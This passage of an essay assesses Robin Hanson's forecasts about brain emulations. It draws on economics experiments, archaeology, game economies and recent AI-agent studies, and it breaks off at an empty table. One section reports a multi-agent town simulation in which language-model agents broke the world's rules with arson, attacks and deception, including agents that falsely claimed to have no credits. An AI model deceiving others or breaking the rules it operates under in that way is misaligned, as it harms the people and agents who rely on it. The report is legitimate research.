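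In industrial societies the average offer is about 44 percent, and people refuse offers below 20 percent roughly half the time. A selfish player can therefore earn more by making a generous offer. If half of all 10 percent offers are refused, a player who makes one keeps 45 percent of the money on average, while a player whose 40 percent offer is sure to be accepted keeps 60 percent. But self-interest does not explain most of the results from the small-scale societies. Where Henrich and colleagues could estimate the most profitable offer, every group except the Hadza of Tanzania offered more than that on average.

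| Group | Economic life | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | Families work almost entirely on their own | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Hunters share meat, often reluctantly | 27% in small camps, 40% in a big one | 13 of 55 |
| Tsimané, Bolivia | Families work almost entirely on their own | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | Accepting a gift creates a debt | 38% | 10 of 25 |
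| Aché, Paraguay | Hunters share meat with the whole camp | 51% | 0 of 51 |

The highest average offer, 58 percent, came from the Lamelara of Indonesia, who hunt whales in canoes with crews of a dozen or more and have to divide the catch. The Gnau and their neighbours the Au refused offers of more than half about as often as they refused low ones. In their societies a large gift makes the receiver subordinate, and the giver can decide later what to ask in return.

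Henrich and colleagues think the players asked themselves what familiar situation the game resembled. In a second game, players could pay into a common pool that the experimenter enlarged and shared out equally. The Orma of Kenya called it the *harambee* game, after the village collections that pay for schools and roads, and gave 58 percent of their money. The Machiguenga, who have no such custom, gave 22 percent.

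The researchers also ranked the societies by how much people relied on markets and how much they gained by working together. People with more experience of markets made more generous offers to strangers. The two rankings explained 68 percent of the variation in average offers between groups, though this figure is imprecise because there were so few societies. A player's age, sex and wealth explained almost nothing.

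The textbook prediction failed in every society, and a forecaster who had studied only students would have been wrong by up to 18 percentage points. Hanson runs the same risk whenever he takes a number from today's office workers. The experiments offer some help with ems, who would trade constantly and work in teams, since trade and teamwork both tended to go with generous offers. But no society in the sample had anything like a clan of identical people. Henrich and colleagues also warn that predictions about new institutions are unreliable if they ignore how those institutions will change what people want. Hanson's wage forecast is safer because it depends on a few unusually willing workers rather than on the average person's sense of fairness.

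### City sizes in ancient Mexico and Mesopotamia

Some patterns have lasted much longer than any custom. In modern countries, larger cities use less land per person. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) states the strongest form of the idea, that such patterns are common to all systems of cities at all times.

The theory behind this starts from a trade-off between the effort of crossing a settlement and the benefit of meeting other people there. If *N* people live in an area *A*, the effort is proportional to the settlement's width, and therefore to √*A*. The benefit is proportional to population density, *N*/*A*. If the settlement spreads until the effort equals the benefit, *A* is proportional to *N* to the power 2/3, so doubling the population increases the area by only 59 percent. In larger cities, streets and canals shape the built-up area, and the exponent should be nearer 5/6,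 which means an increase of 78 percent.

None of this depends on modern technology, so *The Pre-History of Urban Scaling* (Ortman, Cabaniss and colleagues, 2014) tested the prediction on about 1,500 settlements in the Basin of Mexico, dating from 1150 BC to the Spanish conquest and ranging from hamlets to an Aztec capital of about 200,000 people. In settlements with fewer than 5,000 people, the exponent was 0.67, almost exactly as predicted. In the 22 larger ones it was 0.85, though with so few the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.1. Over those centuries states rose and fell and the best maize yields quadrupled, but the relationship hardly changed. A 1960 census of the same region gives an exponent of 0.64.

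However, the population figures for the Aztecs' ancestors are estimates. For most sites, archaeologists multiplied the site's area by a density that they judged from broken pottery on the ground. Using area to estimate population could have created a false pattern. Ortman and colleagues found that if pottery density had nothing to do with area, this method would give an exponent of about 1. They also checked 46 sites where archaeologists had estimated population from the remains of houses, and got an exponent of 0.73.

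Chelazzi and Lawrence (2026), in *The emergence of urban scaling in Ancient Southwest Asia*, show that a related pattern did not always hold. They used published measurements of 1,852 houses at 80 sites, dating from about 13,100 to 580 BC. The theory predicts that people in larger settlements produce more and can build larger houses. With settlement area standing in for population, house size should rise with an exponent of about 0.25. The measured exponent is 0.246 for the Bronze Age and 0.242 for the Iron Age, but only 0.05 for the Neolithic, when people first farmed.

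The Neolithic estimate is too imprecise to rule out 0.25. But when Chelazzi and Lawrence looked only at Bronze Age sites as small as the Neolithic ones, they still found a clear pattern, so the difference is probably real. They think Neolithic villagers did not mix enough for size to matter. They compare the villagers with the Maya, whose larger settlements were less dense, apparently because people gathered occasionally at ceremonial centres instead of mixing every day.

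The theory predicts how much a city produces but not how that output is distributed. Politics had a separate effect on inequality. Larger settlements had more unequal houses only in states and empires, and mainly in their major centres.

Em cities might not meet the theory's conditions. If ems filled a volume instead of an area, the same reasoning would give an exponent of 3/4 instead of 2/3. But for the theory to apply, interaction must get steadily harder with distance, and two kilo-ems less than 15 kilometres apart would notice no delay. Residents must also mix across the city. Ortman and colleagues point out that if residents keep to their own part of a city, its area grows almost in proportion to its population, and eventually extra size brings no extra benefit. Hanson expects many em teams to socialise mostly among themselves, so in this respect his large em city might be more like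 the Maya settlements than the Aztec capital.

### Potions and prices in online games

Economists can't copy a country and change one price, but they can do this with a game world. In *A Test of the Law of Demand in a Virtual World* (2008), Castronova, Bell and colleagues built two copies of a fantasy world based on Shakespeare's *Richard III*, with monsters and treasure. The copies were identical except that a healing potion cost 15 gold pieces in one and 30 in the other. The researchers split 43 students between the two worlds without telling them there was more than one.

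Over a month, players bought an average of 27.1 potions at the low price and 15.4 at the high one, a drop of 43 percent. Castronova and colleagues concluded that people follow the law of demand, buying less of something when its price rises, even when they are playing fantasy characters. The evidence is limited because the players were students from two courses on video games, most were men, and the software didn't record who bought what, so the researchers couldn't properly calculate the margin of error.

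The result also requires very little rationality. Players spent about 407 gold pieces each on potions in the cheap world and 463 in the expensive one. Someone who always spent the same amount on potions, without thinking about the price, would have bought half as many when the price doubled. The law of demand therefore holds partly because a fixed amount of money buys less at a higher price. This may help explain why, as Castronova and colleagues note, other researchers had found normal economic behaviour in prisoner-of-war camps, in mental wards and among pigeons.

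A larger study examined 314 million transactions in the game *EverQuest II*. According to USC Annenberg's *How would a massive multiplayer game respond to an economic collapse?*, the game's economy moved in the directions that theory predicts but fluctuated much more than most real economies. On one server, prices rose more than 50 percent in five months as new money came in and the population changed. Behavioural parameters from ordinary countries would have been a poor guide to the size of that change.

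Game economies are not fully independent evidence because, as Slate points out, players already know how real markets work. This is a serious objection to using games to predict how aliens would trade, but it matters less for ems, since every em would remember a human life that included shops and wages.

### Can anyone predict the effects of a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he had proved that nobody can predict the course of history. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out Popper's argument from the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper reasoned that human history depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict scientifically how knowledge will grow, because anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it.

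If Popper is right, Hanson's scenario seems open to objection, because all of it follows from an invention that nobody has made. The best reply is that Hanson asks what would happen *if* ems became cheap, and Popper explicitly allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. So Hanson doesn't need to predict the invention or know how to build an em. An economist in 1850 could have worked out some effects of a machine that carried people through the air at 500 miles an hour without knowing how to build one.

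This reply protects only part of the book, because Popper's argument still applies to anything that ems might discover, and fast ems would do a great deal of research. Hanson assumes that nobody learns to redesign minds beyond a few tweaks during the era, which is a prediction about the growth of knowledge. His forecasts for the first months of the era are therefore safer than those for the end. His guess that ems would arrive before other kinds of advanced AI was also a prediction about discoveries, and an unconditional one.

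### Farrell and the speed of convergence

Farrell's objection in Washington Monthly applies even if nobody discovers anything. He thinks Hanson combines two ideas, that societies evolve and that evolution quickly leads them to the most efficient institutions. Farrell doubts the second. Companies do come to resemble one another, but he thinks politics and people's tendency to copy others like themselves explain this at least as well as companies finding the best way to work. Better arrangements may emerge, but haltingly and in unexpected ways.

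Farrell prefers the approach of Ernest Gellner, who wrote *Plough, Sword and Book*. Gellner thought scholars could identify the factors that limit a society's options, even if they could not predict which option it would take. Farming made large states possible, for instance, but did not determine whether a king, a council or a priesthood would run them.

Hanson answers with a weather analogy in Overcoming Bias' *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*. Nobody can forecast rain on a particular day next year, but a change in the atmosphere can still shift the climate predictably. He says his scenario is a single point with wide uncertainty around it. He also asks whether Farrell really believes that societies are as likely to move away from efficient practices as towards them. Hanson adds that if nobody can know anything about the overall distribution of futures, Farrell has no grounds for expecting more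 hierarchy than markets.

Farrell's claim was about speed, though, and a tendency towards efficiency can be real but slow. Its effect during the em era depends on the number of rivals. Thousands of em firms could compete, and managers running at a thousand times human speed could try and abandon many methods in a calendar month. Laws and property rights usually cover a whole city or country. If most ems lived in a few huge cities, few legal systems would compete, and a bad one could last for the whole era. Hanson's forecasts about how firms work are therefore better supported than his forecasts about courts and property.

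### Would ems respect human property?

Ordinary humans in Hanson's scenario can't earn wages, so their lives depend on property rights. They own nearly everything when the em era begins, and in a passage that Caplan quotes on Bet On It, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that they become the era's retirees. People today could take retirees' savings but don't, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone relies on, and partly because many of them have personal ties to retirees. Hanson thinks ems might leave humans' savings alone for the same reasons.

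This is an equilibrium argument, and Hanson says it requires humans and ems to share the same or closely connected legal and financial systems and to keep many direct social ties. Present-day workers also expect to retire themselves, whereas ems could not expect to become retired humans. Hanson answers that they could expect to become retired ems, who would be vulnerable in similar ways.

Caplan objects that ems would have so long to change their minds. He assumes a 0.5 percent risk that humans lose their wealth in each em generation, with 100 generations in a year. Humans would then have a 39 percent chance of losing their wealth within a year (1 − 0.995^100). With a more realistic 40 generations, the chance would be 18 percent.

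The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same in every generation and that each generation decides independently. Other assumptions give very different results, even with 100 generations and the same risk at the start:

| Risk of seizure | Chance that humans lose their wealth |
|---|---|
| 0.5% in every generation, independently | 39% |
| Starts at 0.5% and falls by a twentieth each generation | 9% |
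| Starts at 0.5% and rises by a fiftieth each generation | 79% |
| The first generation decides, and all later ones follow it | 0.5% |

The risk might fall if respect for human property became a habit that ems built other laws on, but it might rise as fewer ems had friends among living humans, or as humans came to look like idle owners from the distant past. Social ties, one of Hanson's two reasons for hope, would probably weaken, since a human who took a week's holiday would be out of touch for what a kilo-em experiences as 19 years.

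Caplan's 0.5 percent is only an illustration, but it may be too favorable to Hanson. It implies one seizure in 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and few human owners have been safe for nearly that long. A seizure can also leave everyone else's property rights intact. In the 1530s Henry VIII took the land of England's monasteries and sold much of it to other landowners, whose rights the courts kept enforcing. Ems could likewise pass a law against human owners that didn't affect em retirees.

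Baum thinks ems might not need a law to take humans' wealth. He expects such clever, profit-seeking workers to trick, threaten or entice humans out of it, leaving them to die out or scrape by. Speed would make this easier, since a human who took one day to consider an investment would give a kilo-em salesman almost three years to prepare the next offer. Hanson's point about stability doesn't address this risk, because a long series of bad bargains would not threaten the legal system.

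Hanson replied to Caplan that a reasonable hope is very different from telling people not to worry. He said he had offered few guarantees and could say little about what would happen to humans after the em era, which lasts a year or two. On Econlib, Caplan pointed out that his own calculation concerned the first year and asked what was wrong with it. Caplan doesn't expect the seizure, because he thinks employers would copy only docile ems. He argues that it would follow if ems were as ambitious and independent as people, as Hanson describes them.

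If Hanson's argument is right, humans might protect themselves by keeping their savings in the same funds as em retirees, with no record of which owners were human. Ems would then find it hard to rob one group without robbing the other. Humans would have to set this up early, while they still wrote the laws.

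## Whether human behavioural parameters carry over to digital minds

A pattern can hold in a new society while the numbers that go with it change. Ems would probably buy less of something when its price rose, for example, but a forecaster also needs to know how much less. Hanson takes many such behavioural parameters from humans, including how long people work, how quickly they tire and what makes them try harder. Economists have known for half a century that these numbers can change even when people stay the same.

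### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, economists were using large statistical models to forecast the economy and compare government policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas accepted that these models forecast well over short periods. But he argued that they couldn't predict a new policy's effects, because they were estimated from how people had behaved under old policies. People base their decisions partly on what they expect, so when a new policy changes their expectations, their decisions change, and so do the relationships the models measured.

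Suppose most of a family's extra income has come as one-off bonuses, which it mostly saves. An economist who watches the family for twenty years finds that it spends $300 of every extra $1,000. The government then promises every family an extra $1,000 a year for life. The economist predicts that this family will spend another $300 in the first year, but it spends $900. It knows the money will keep coming, and it has always wanted to spend about nine-tenths of the income it can count on.

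Lucas estimated how large such errors could be. Governments sometimes offer companies a tax credit for buying equipment, and economists had calculated the effect as if companies expected each credit to last forever. But when a credit is temporary, companies bring their purchases forward to catch it. If credits typically lasted one year and returned after five, Lucas calculated, the effect would be about 4.5 times the standard estimate. If they came and went every other year, it would be about 7 times. He thought realistic delays in investment would reduce these figures but still leave a large gap.

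A regime change is a change in circumstances large enough to alter the relationships measured before it. A new tax rule is a small one, and the arrival of ems would be an enormous one. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a retiring em that has saved $10 and whose hardware costs $100 a year at normal speed. If the em slows down a thousandfold, its hardware costs 10 cents a year, which it can pay indefinitely from 1 percent interest on its savings. It would then experience about one week every twenty years. A human whose savings, like the em's, cover about five weeks of normal expenses can't retire. So the share of income that humans save would be a poor guide to how much ems would save, even if ems wanted a secure old age just as much.

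Lucas's remedy was to work out people's behaviour again from what they want and what they know about their new circumstances. Hanson often does the same, as when he reasons about em retirement from the cost of hardware. But the remedy works only if people's wants stay the same. Lucas expected one such want in his model of inflation, people's willingness to shift work between now and later, to be fairly stable, at least among countries at a similar level of development.

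Ems' wants might not be stable. Employers could choose whose wants to copy and then edit those wants, and copies of one person might come to care more about their group than about themselves.

### Choosing who gets copied

Hanson reasons from how people usually behave, but he also says employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan uses this point to object on Bet On It that employers would choose "robot-like" workers.

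Caplan is right that averages are a poor guide here. If employers copied the best thousand of 10 billion people, each would be in the top one in 10 million. For a normally distributed trait, that is more than five standard deviations above average.

Other traits would shift only to the extent that they correlate with productivity. Suppose docility and productivity have a weak correlation of 0.2. Someone five standard deviations above average in productivity would typically be one standard deviation above average in docility, or more docile than 84 percent of people. If the correlation were minus 0.2, that person would typically be less docile than 84 percent of people.

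Employers could also select for docility directly, but they would have to accept less able workers. If abilities are spread as Hanson assumes, the tenth-best person in the world is about 8 percent less productive than the best, and the thousandth-best is about a quarter less. An employer could therefore pick the most docile of the top ten and lose fairly little output. Picking the most docile of the top thousand could reduce output by a quarter, a loss few firms could sustain in such a competitive economy unless docility itself saved them as much.

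In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that workers have already changed a great deal. People in rich countries now accept far more open ranking and domination at work than most foragers or farmers would have, yet we still understand those ancestors by analogy with ourselves. He expects ems to be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today, but similar enough for the analogy to be useful. He adds that the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive.

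That suggests measuring parameters in exceptional people, as Hanson sometimes does. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he uses the ages at which artists do their best work to argue that most working ems would be near a peak age. Painters who experiment as they go peak at about 46 to 52, and those who start from a clear concept at about 24 to 34. But he bases the hour-long spur on fatigue rates for people in general, although an employer who could choose anyone in the world would look for someone who tires slowly. If that person tired half as fast and took two minutes to start a task, the best lifespan for a spur would rise from about 63 minutes to 89.

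### Drugs, reward switches and an economy without purposes

Hanson allows only small changes to em minds, but Alexander thinks these would remove most of what makes ems human.

Stimulants such as Adderall already help people focus, but doctors have to limit the dose because the drugs can be addictive and harm the body. An em has no body to harm, and its employer could apply the drug's effect to one part of the brain, switch it off at will, and restore the em from a backup if something went wrong. Alexander expects employers to keep every worker on such a treatment permanently and to raise the dose if an em begins to daydream.

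His second example is control of the brain's reward centre, which produces feelings of pleasure and motivation. Ems who controlled their own reward centres could feel as good as they liked at any time, so leisure would no longer matter. If employers had control instead, they could make workers who only ever wanted to think about their current task. Research would also speed up, because scientists could test each change on thousands of copies and reload any that died.

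Alexander connects this to what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he finds in the philosopher Nick Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers are supporting families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers drive children to football practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with more profitable machines. Banks run by algorithms replace the shareholders. Finally the customers disappear, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Such an economy could keep growing, and even colonise space, without anyone in it wanting anything for its own sake.

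Alexander sees Hanson's world as an early stage of this process. Ems already lack bodies and don't have children in the ordinary way, and competition would next remove their leisure, love and wandering thoughts. Hanson's forecasts about hardware costs and signal delays could still hold after those losses, but his chapters on friendship, religion and romance would no longer apply.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that human habits are more useful than they look. They arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expects people to repair and reuse them before discarding them. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. People whose minds wander notice problems and opportunities they would miss while focused on a task. Workers who only do their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build alliances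 and understand office politics, and love and sex can help people form these alliances. He offers no assurances about the long term.

This defence works better for some ems than for others. A manager who works for years needs to have allies and notice trouble early, but a spur that performs one operation and then ends does not. Hanson expects most ems at any moment to be spurs. The argument from ancestry is also weak for sexual desire, which Hanson thinks ems might suppress.

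A reader of Hanson's reply asked how quickly ems would change. An em that did the same work with 10 percent less processing power could take over a whole industry. Its designers could then collect 5 percent of the industry's wages as a licence fee, so many people would research such improvements. Hanson's view of human habits may therefore hold early in the em era but no longer hold by its end.

### Whether pain would pay

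Caplan asks why owners wouldn't use hunger, exhaustion or pain to motivate ems. He adds that the best way for owners to make such threats believable would be to carry them out.

Hanson replies that competition has often been fierce in history, yet most people weren't slaves. He adds that the forced labourers of Nazi Germany and Stalin's Russia aren't known for high productivity, and nor are today's slaves. He also says employers mostly use other motives when they want people to be creative, think carefully, take the initiative or persuade others. In his reply, he cites no study of forced labour for the historical claims, so this part of his case is weaker than his evidence about free workers.

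Low em wages also support Hanson's view for ordinary jobs, because they leave an owner little to gain from coercion. If free ems live 10 percent above subsistence, as he guesses, an owner who provided only subsistence would save about 9 percent of the cost of a free worker. Coercion would lose money if it reduced output by more than that, even before the cost of guards.

But owners of ems would have options that no slave owner has had. Hanson asks who thinks torture would make the most productive people more productive "in the long run", but a spur wouldn't exist long enough for that to matter. Its owner could terrify it for an hour, delete it and start again from an undamaged copy. The owner could also try a thousand different threats on a thousand copies and keep whichever worked best. An owner who controlled an em's reward centre might not need pain. Past slaves mostly resented their masters,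 so we can learn little from their productivity about workers whose resentment an owner could switch off.

### Copies that act as one

Economists usually assume that individuals act in their own interest. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition among ems would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members willingly die for the group's aims.

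A superorganism could give every short task to a spur copied from an em at its most alert. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. It could also teach a million copies in different ways, make the next generation from the one that learned best, and delete the others. It could test a copy's loyalty in staged situations, then use identical copies for sensitive jobs and replace those copies before experience changed them.

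Copies who shared their clan's aims also wouldn't undercut one another's wages, so the clan could recover what it had spent on training them. Hanson relies on contracts to solve this problem.

In a world of subsistence wages, even a small advantage would be decisive. A group 5 percent more productive than its rivals could pay up to 5 percent more for hardware, and the others could no longer afford to run. Superorganisms would also have an advantage in war. Shulman imagines an attack that would destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation that would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could treat the losses like its routine deletions and rebuild on captured resources.

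Few people today would volunteer for such a life, but employers would need only a few volunteers. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the person dies. Even an em that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to make them loyal to one another. If it planned to split into two copies and cared equally about both, it would want each to care about the other.

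Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. The parts of one brain share values closely, as do the members of a team, but the members of a nation or species share them much less. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that kept returning to a single saved version would therefore lose much of its innovation. That version might do an average job well but do each particular job worse than a specialist would. Hanson also thinks property, contracts and trade would achieve most of the same gains more easily. For example, an em could agree before its creation to end when it could no longer pay its rent.

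Hanson's point about innovation applies best to jobs that change and require long experience. For short, repetitive tasks, a group loses little by starting from the same saved version every time. Hanson accepts that all the workers in one kind of job might be copies of a single trained em and might coordinate a little better as a result, so he and Shulman mainly disagree about how large such groups would become. Contracts also help less in Shulman's example of war, because no court can make two hostile powers keep an agreement.

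If Shulman is right, measurements of self-interest and fear of death in humans would not help predict how a single em behaves. But economics might still describe how superorganisms deal with one another, as it describes firms today without assuming that their departments compete.

### Language models in an economic game

Nobody can experiment on ems yet, but researchers have given trained AI systems some of the tests used on people. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) used the 11–20 money request game. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

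The safe choice is 20. But a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. If the other player is likely to think of that too, 18 is better, and so on. The number a player chooses therefore shows how many steps ahead they are thinking. In the original experiment, with 108 people, the typical choice was 17, which is three steps below 20.

Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions with each of eight language models between February and April 2024. The advanced models other than GPT-3.5 mostly chose 19 or 20, while GPT-3.5 gave more varied answers than people did. None of the eight matched the spread of human choices.

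The answers also depended on details unrelated to the rules. Some models chose differently when the instructions were in Chinese instead of English, or when the researchers told them to play as a human or as a rational player. Giving the models the age, income, religion and other details of 143 real Americans didn't make their choices more human. When the researchers included sample answers, the models mostly copied them.

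Only one method produced a human-like spread of answers. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the original players' choices and reasons, and could then no longer statistically distinguish its answers from the human ones. But its training data included the answers it had to match. Centaur, which other researchers had trained on a large collection of human experiments, still played differently from people.

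This resembles the problem Lucas found in economic forecasting, where a model can fit past behaviour and still fail when the rules change. In one variation of the 11–20 game, asking for 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People chose 19 more often under this rule, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered exactly as before. Memorisation may explain why earlier models had done well on a more famous game that tests the same kind of reasoning. The eight models could recite that game's instructions 75 to 100 percent of the time, but could almost never recite those of the 11–20 game.

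These models are now very old, and some of their mistakes came from misreading the rules, which newer models probably do less often. But better reasoning wouldn't necessarily make a model more like a person, since a perfect player would also be a poor stand-in for the people in the original experiment.

Language models predict people well in some settings. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) describes research in which GPT-4 forecast the direction and relative size of effects in many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. In another project, researchers interviewed real people and built an AI agent from each interview, and the agents matched those people's survey answers almost as well as people match their own answers when asked again. But Madden also reports that simulated groups tend to vary too little, and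 that a model's prediction for the hundredth participant can depend on the order in which it generated the others. Madden recommends using the models for predictions close to their training data, with real human answers as the standard.

None of these failures is evidence that ems would play differently from people, because a language model learns to play from text, while an em would play with a copy of somebody's brain. If a person usually asks for 17 and their em usually asks for 20, the emulation is bad. So these games could help check the first ems. But a few familiar tests wouldn't be enough, since some language models did well on the famous game and badly on the obscure one. An em could also pass every test at human speed and still behave differently after a subjective century among its own copies.

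### Identical worlds with different minds

Longer experiments put AI agents in a shared world and let them run it. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built five copies of a small town with more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall where agents could vote on new laws. Each town had ten agents, with the same roles, resources and rules. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents had to keep up their energy or die. A different language model controlled all ten agents in each of the first four towns, and a mixture of the four models controlled those in the fifth. The simulation lasted 15 days.

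| Model | Survivors in its own town | New constitutional articles | Crimes as a share of actions in its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 32 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 12 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The Grok agents attacked one another, set fires and were all dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, but they didn't cooperate and died without casting a vote. The Gemini agents all survived despite constant crime. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of those votes were in favour. Three agents survived in the mixed town.

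The agents in Claude's town were less honest than its crime rate suggests. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the record of their credits and confirmed 18 cases of deception, more than in any other town. In nearly all of these cases, an agent begging for credits claimed to have none when it still had some.

The towns also differed in how much agents gave each other. The average was 4.44 credits per agent per day in the mixed town, 1.40 in Gemini's town and 0.81 in Claude's. A forecaster who used one town's average to predict another's could have been wrong by a factor of up to about 5.5, even though the towns had the same rules.

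Ten agents running on one model are perhaps the closest thing anyone has observed to a clan of copies. The results give some support to Caplan's view that an em society would depend heavily on who was copied, because the same institutions worked in one town and collapsed in another. But different companies trained the four models in different ways, while all ems would start with human brains, so two clans might differ much less than Claude and Grok do.

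Behaviour also depended on which other agents were in the town. Grok's crime rate was about ten times lower in the mixed town than in its own. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the calmer agents there restrained Grok's agents, which may also have had fewer attacks to respond to. Claude's own town had the most confirmed lies, but its agents in the mixed town had none, though there were only two of them. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers need to study the traits each agent gets from training together with the society around it. Psychologists have long debated, in a similar way, whether personality or circumstances explain how people act. If ems' behaviour also depends on the society around them, tests on one copy in a laboratory might not reveal how a million copies would treat each other.

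The evidence is still thin. Akkil and colleagues report figures from one run of each town, although they say repeated runs turned out broadly the same. They also used cheaper models rather than the companies' best, and don't claim to rank the models.

The experiment also left out the process that matters most in Hanson's scenario, the repeated copying of whichever workers earn the most. This copying could soon make the typical resident of an em economy very different from the people who founded it. The agents in the experiment could create new agents by vote, but no town ever gained one. In the mixed town, the survivors approved a newcomer called Lux and published a letter of welcome, but Lux never appeared. The experiment therefore can't show how quickly the typical resident would change or which traits would spread.

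## Applying the method to trained AI instead of brain emulations

*The Age of Em* describes workers copied from human brains, but trained AI systems became useful workers first. If Hanson's method works only for copied people, we can learn little from it about the AI that companies use. But some of his conclusions don't depend on human brains, and other writers have begun to reason about trained systems in much the same way.

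### Why Hanson expected emulations first

In informal conversations, Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had advanced towards human abilities in the past twenty years. Slate Star Codex reports that they had noticed about 5 to 10 percent of the progress they thought necessary. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, though Alexander gives Hanson's conclusion as at least 400. Hanson thought ems were roughly a century away, by which time AI researchers would have covered only another 25 to 50 percent of the distance.

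The estimate depends heavily on steady progress. If researchers covered 5 percent in the first twenty years and doubled their pace every twenty years after that, they would finish in under 90 years. Hanson considered this possibility, but replied that increasing research funding usually increases progress by a much smaller proportion.

Hanson also expected intelligence to improve through many small changes, as living things and industries do. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he contrasts this with academic subjects, which he says often reduce to a few simple principles. If he was right, no single discovery could give a machine general ability, and programmers would have to build its skills piece by piece. Emulation would avoid that work because a brain already contains all the pieces.

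Ems might still have work even if AI is good. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson points out that new technologies often fail to replace old ones everywhere, as people still walk and buy paper books. Computers gain on human workers partly because hardware keeps improving and brains do not. Ems would run on the same hardware as other software, so Hanson expected them to win back many jobs people had lost to computers. He thought his book would still be relevant if ems earned only 10 percent of world income, and he raised his estimate of the chance that it would be a useful guide to 80 percent. The post gives the book's original figure as 5 percent, although Alexander had quoted it as 10.

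### Alexander's objections and what happened

Alexander found Hanson's case against AI "somewhat motivated". Published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers put human-level AI less than fifty years away. Hanson acknowledged these surveys but preferred his own conversations. For brain emulation, he relied on a few hopeful futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, asked no neuroscientists. His evidence on research funding came from a study of government spending on agriculture, but Alexander thought private research money had much larger effects.

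Alexander also argued from the history of engineering. Cars do not have artificial muscles, the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings, and power stations do not burn fuel the way living cells do. In each case, engineers found their own solution before anyone could copy the biological one. By 2016, brain researchers had not managed to simulate even a nematode, a tiny worm with very few neurons, and a $1.3 billion attempt to simulate a small part of a rat's brain had failed. Alexander contrasted this with the progress of AI programs, which were beating chess grandmasters.

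In *Lena, or the road not taken*, Belkin thinks a sensible forecaster 25 years ago would have bet against seeing either trained AI or brain emulation in a lifetime. Machine learning has since produced digital intelligence, but brain measurement has not. In the short story Belkin discusses, set after 2073, uploaded brains operate vehicles, write reports and translate. Trained AI systems already do all three, and they also write software and carry out research. Customers pay for this work, while brain researchers are still working towards a faithful emulation of a fruit fly.

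Alexander was less accurate about what the winning technology would be like. Language models learned from human writing and talk like people, whereas he expected AI so inhuman that authors would struggle to write sympathetic stories about it. He accused Hanson of keeping people at the centre of the future for the same reason that *Star Wars* gives its starfighters human pilots.

### How Hanson compares ems with language models

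When language models first became famous, Hanson wrote in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that emulations were still "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human-level intelligence first. His median date for human-level AI was about 2150, and he offered to bet that it would not arrive within thirty years. His own experience had made him cautious. In 1983 he read about dramatic AI demonstrations, left his physics course and spent nine years in AI research, and he concluded that such demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950.

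He proposed watching income instead of AI demonstrations. Human workers earned far more than machines did, machines more than computers, and computers more than AI. He would worry about AI displacing people once its share of income became large, but that share was tiny and had been rising very slowly. The measure is sensible, but he can no longer point to slow growth, because Korinek and McKelvey found that US spending on AI services was doubling in under ten months.

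In a more recent interview (Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*), Hanson still gives ems a "substantial chance" of being the first human-level AI. He says excitement about AI has come in bursts roughly every thirty years, and he doubts that this one is the last. Earlier bursts are a weak guide to this one because their systems mostly impressed people in demonstrations, while today's systems do paid work in many occupations.

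Hanson prefers to write about ems mainly because he finds them easier to predict, whereas even language models could still develop in a vast number of ways. He also thinks an em world would contain more of what most people value. These are good reasons to choose ems as a subject, but they don't make ems more likely to arrive before trained AI.

Hanson's technical comparison is more relevant to the odds. He thinks the brain's software is unusually well integrated, while programmers build artificial software from separate modules, which makes it quicker to write but also quicker to decay as people modify it. That describes conventional programs well, but programmers don't assemble language models this way. Training adjusts one large network as a whole, so a language model may share some of the integration that he thought would keep ems competitive.

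### Sorting the conclusions

The book's chapter summaries, which Hanson published online, make it possible to separate conclusions about copied software from conclusions about human minds.

| Conclusion about ems | What it rests on | Does it apply to trained AI? |
|---|---|---|
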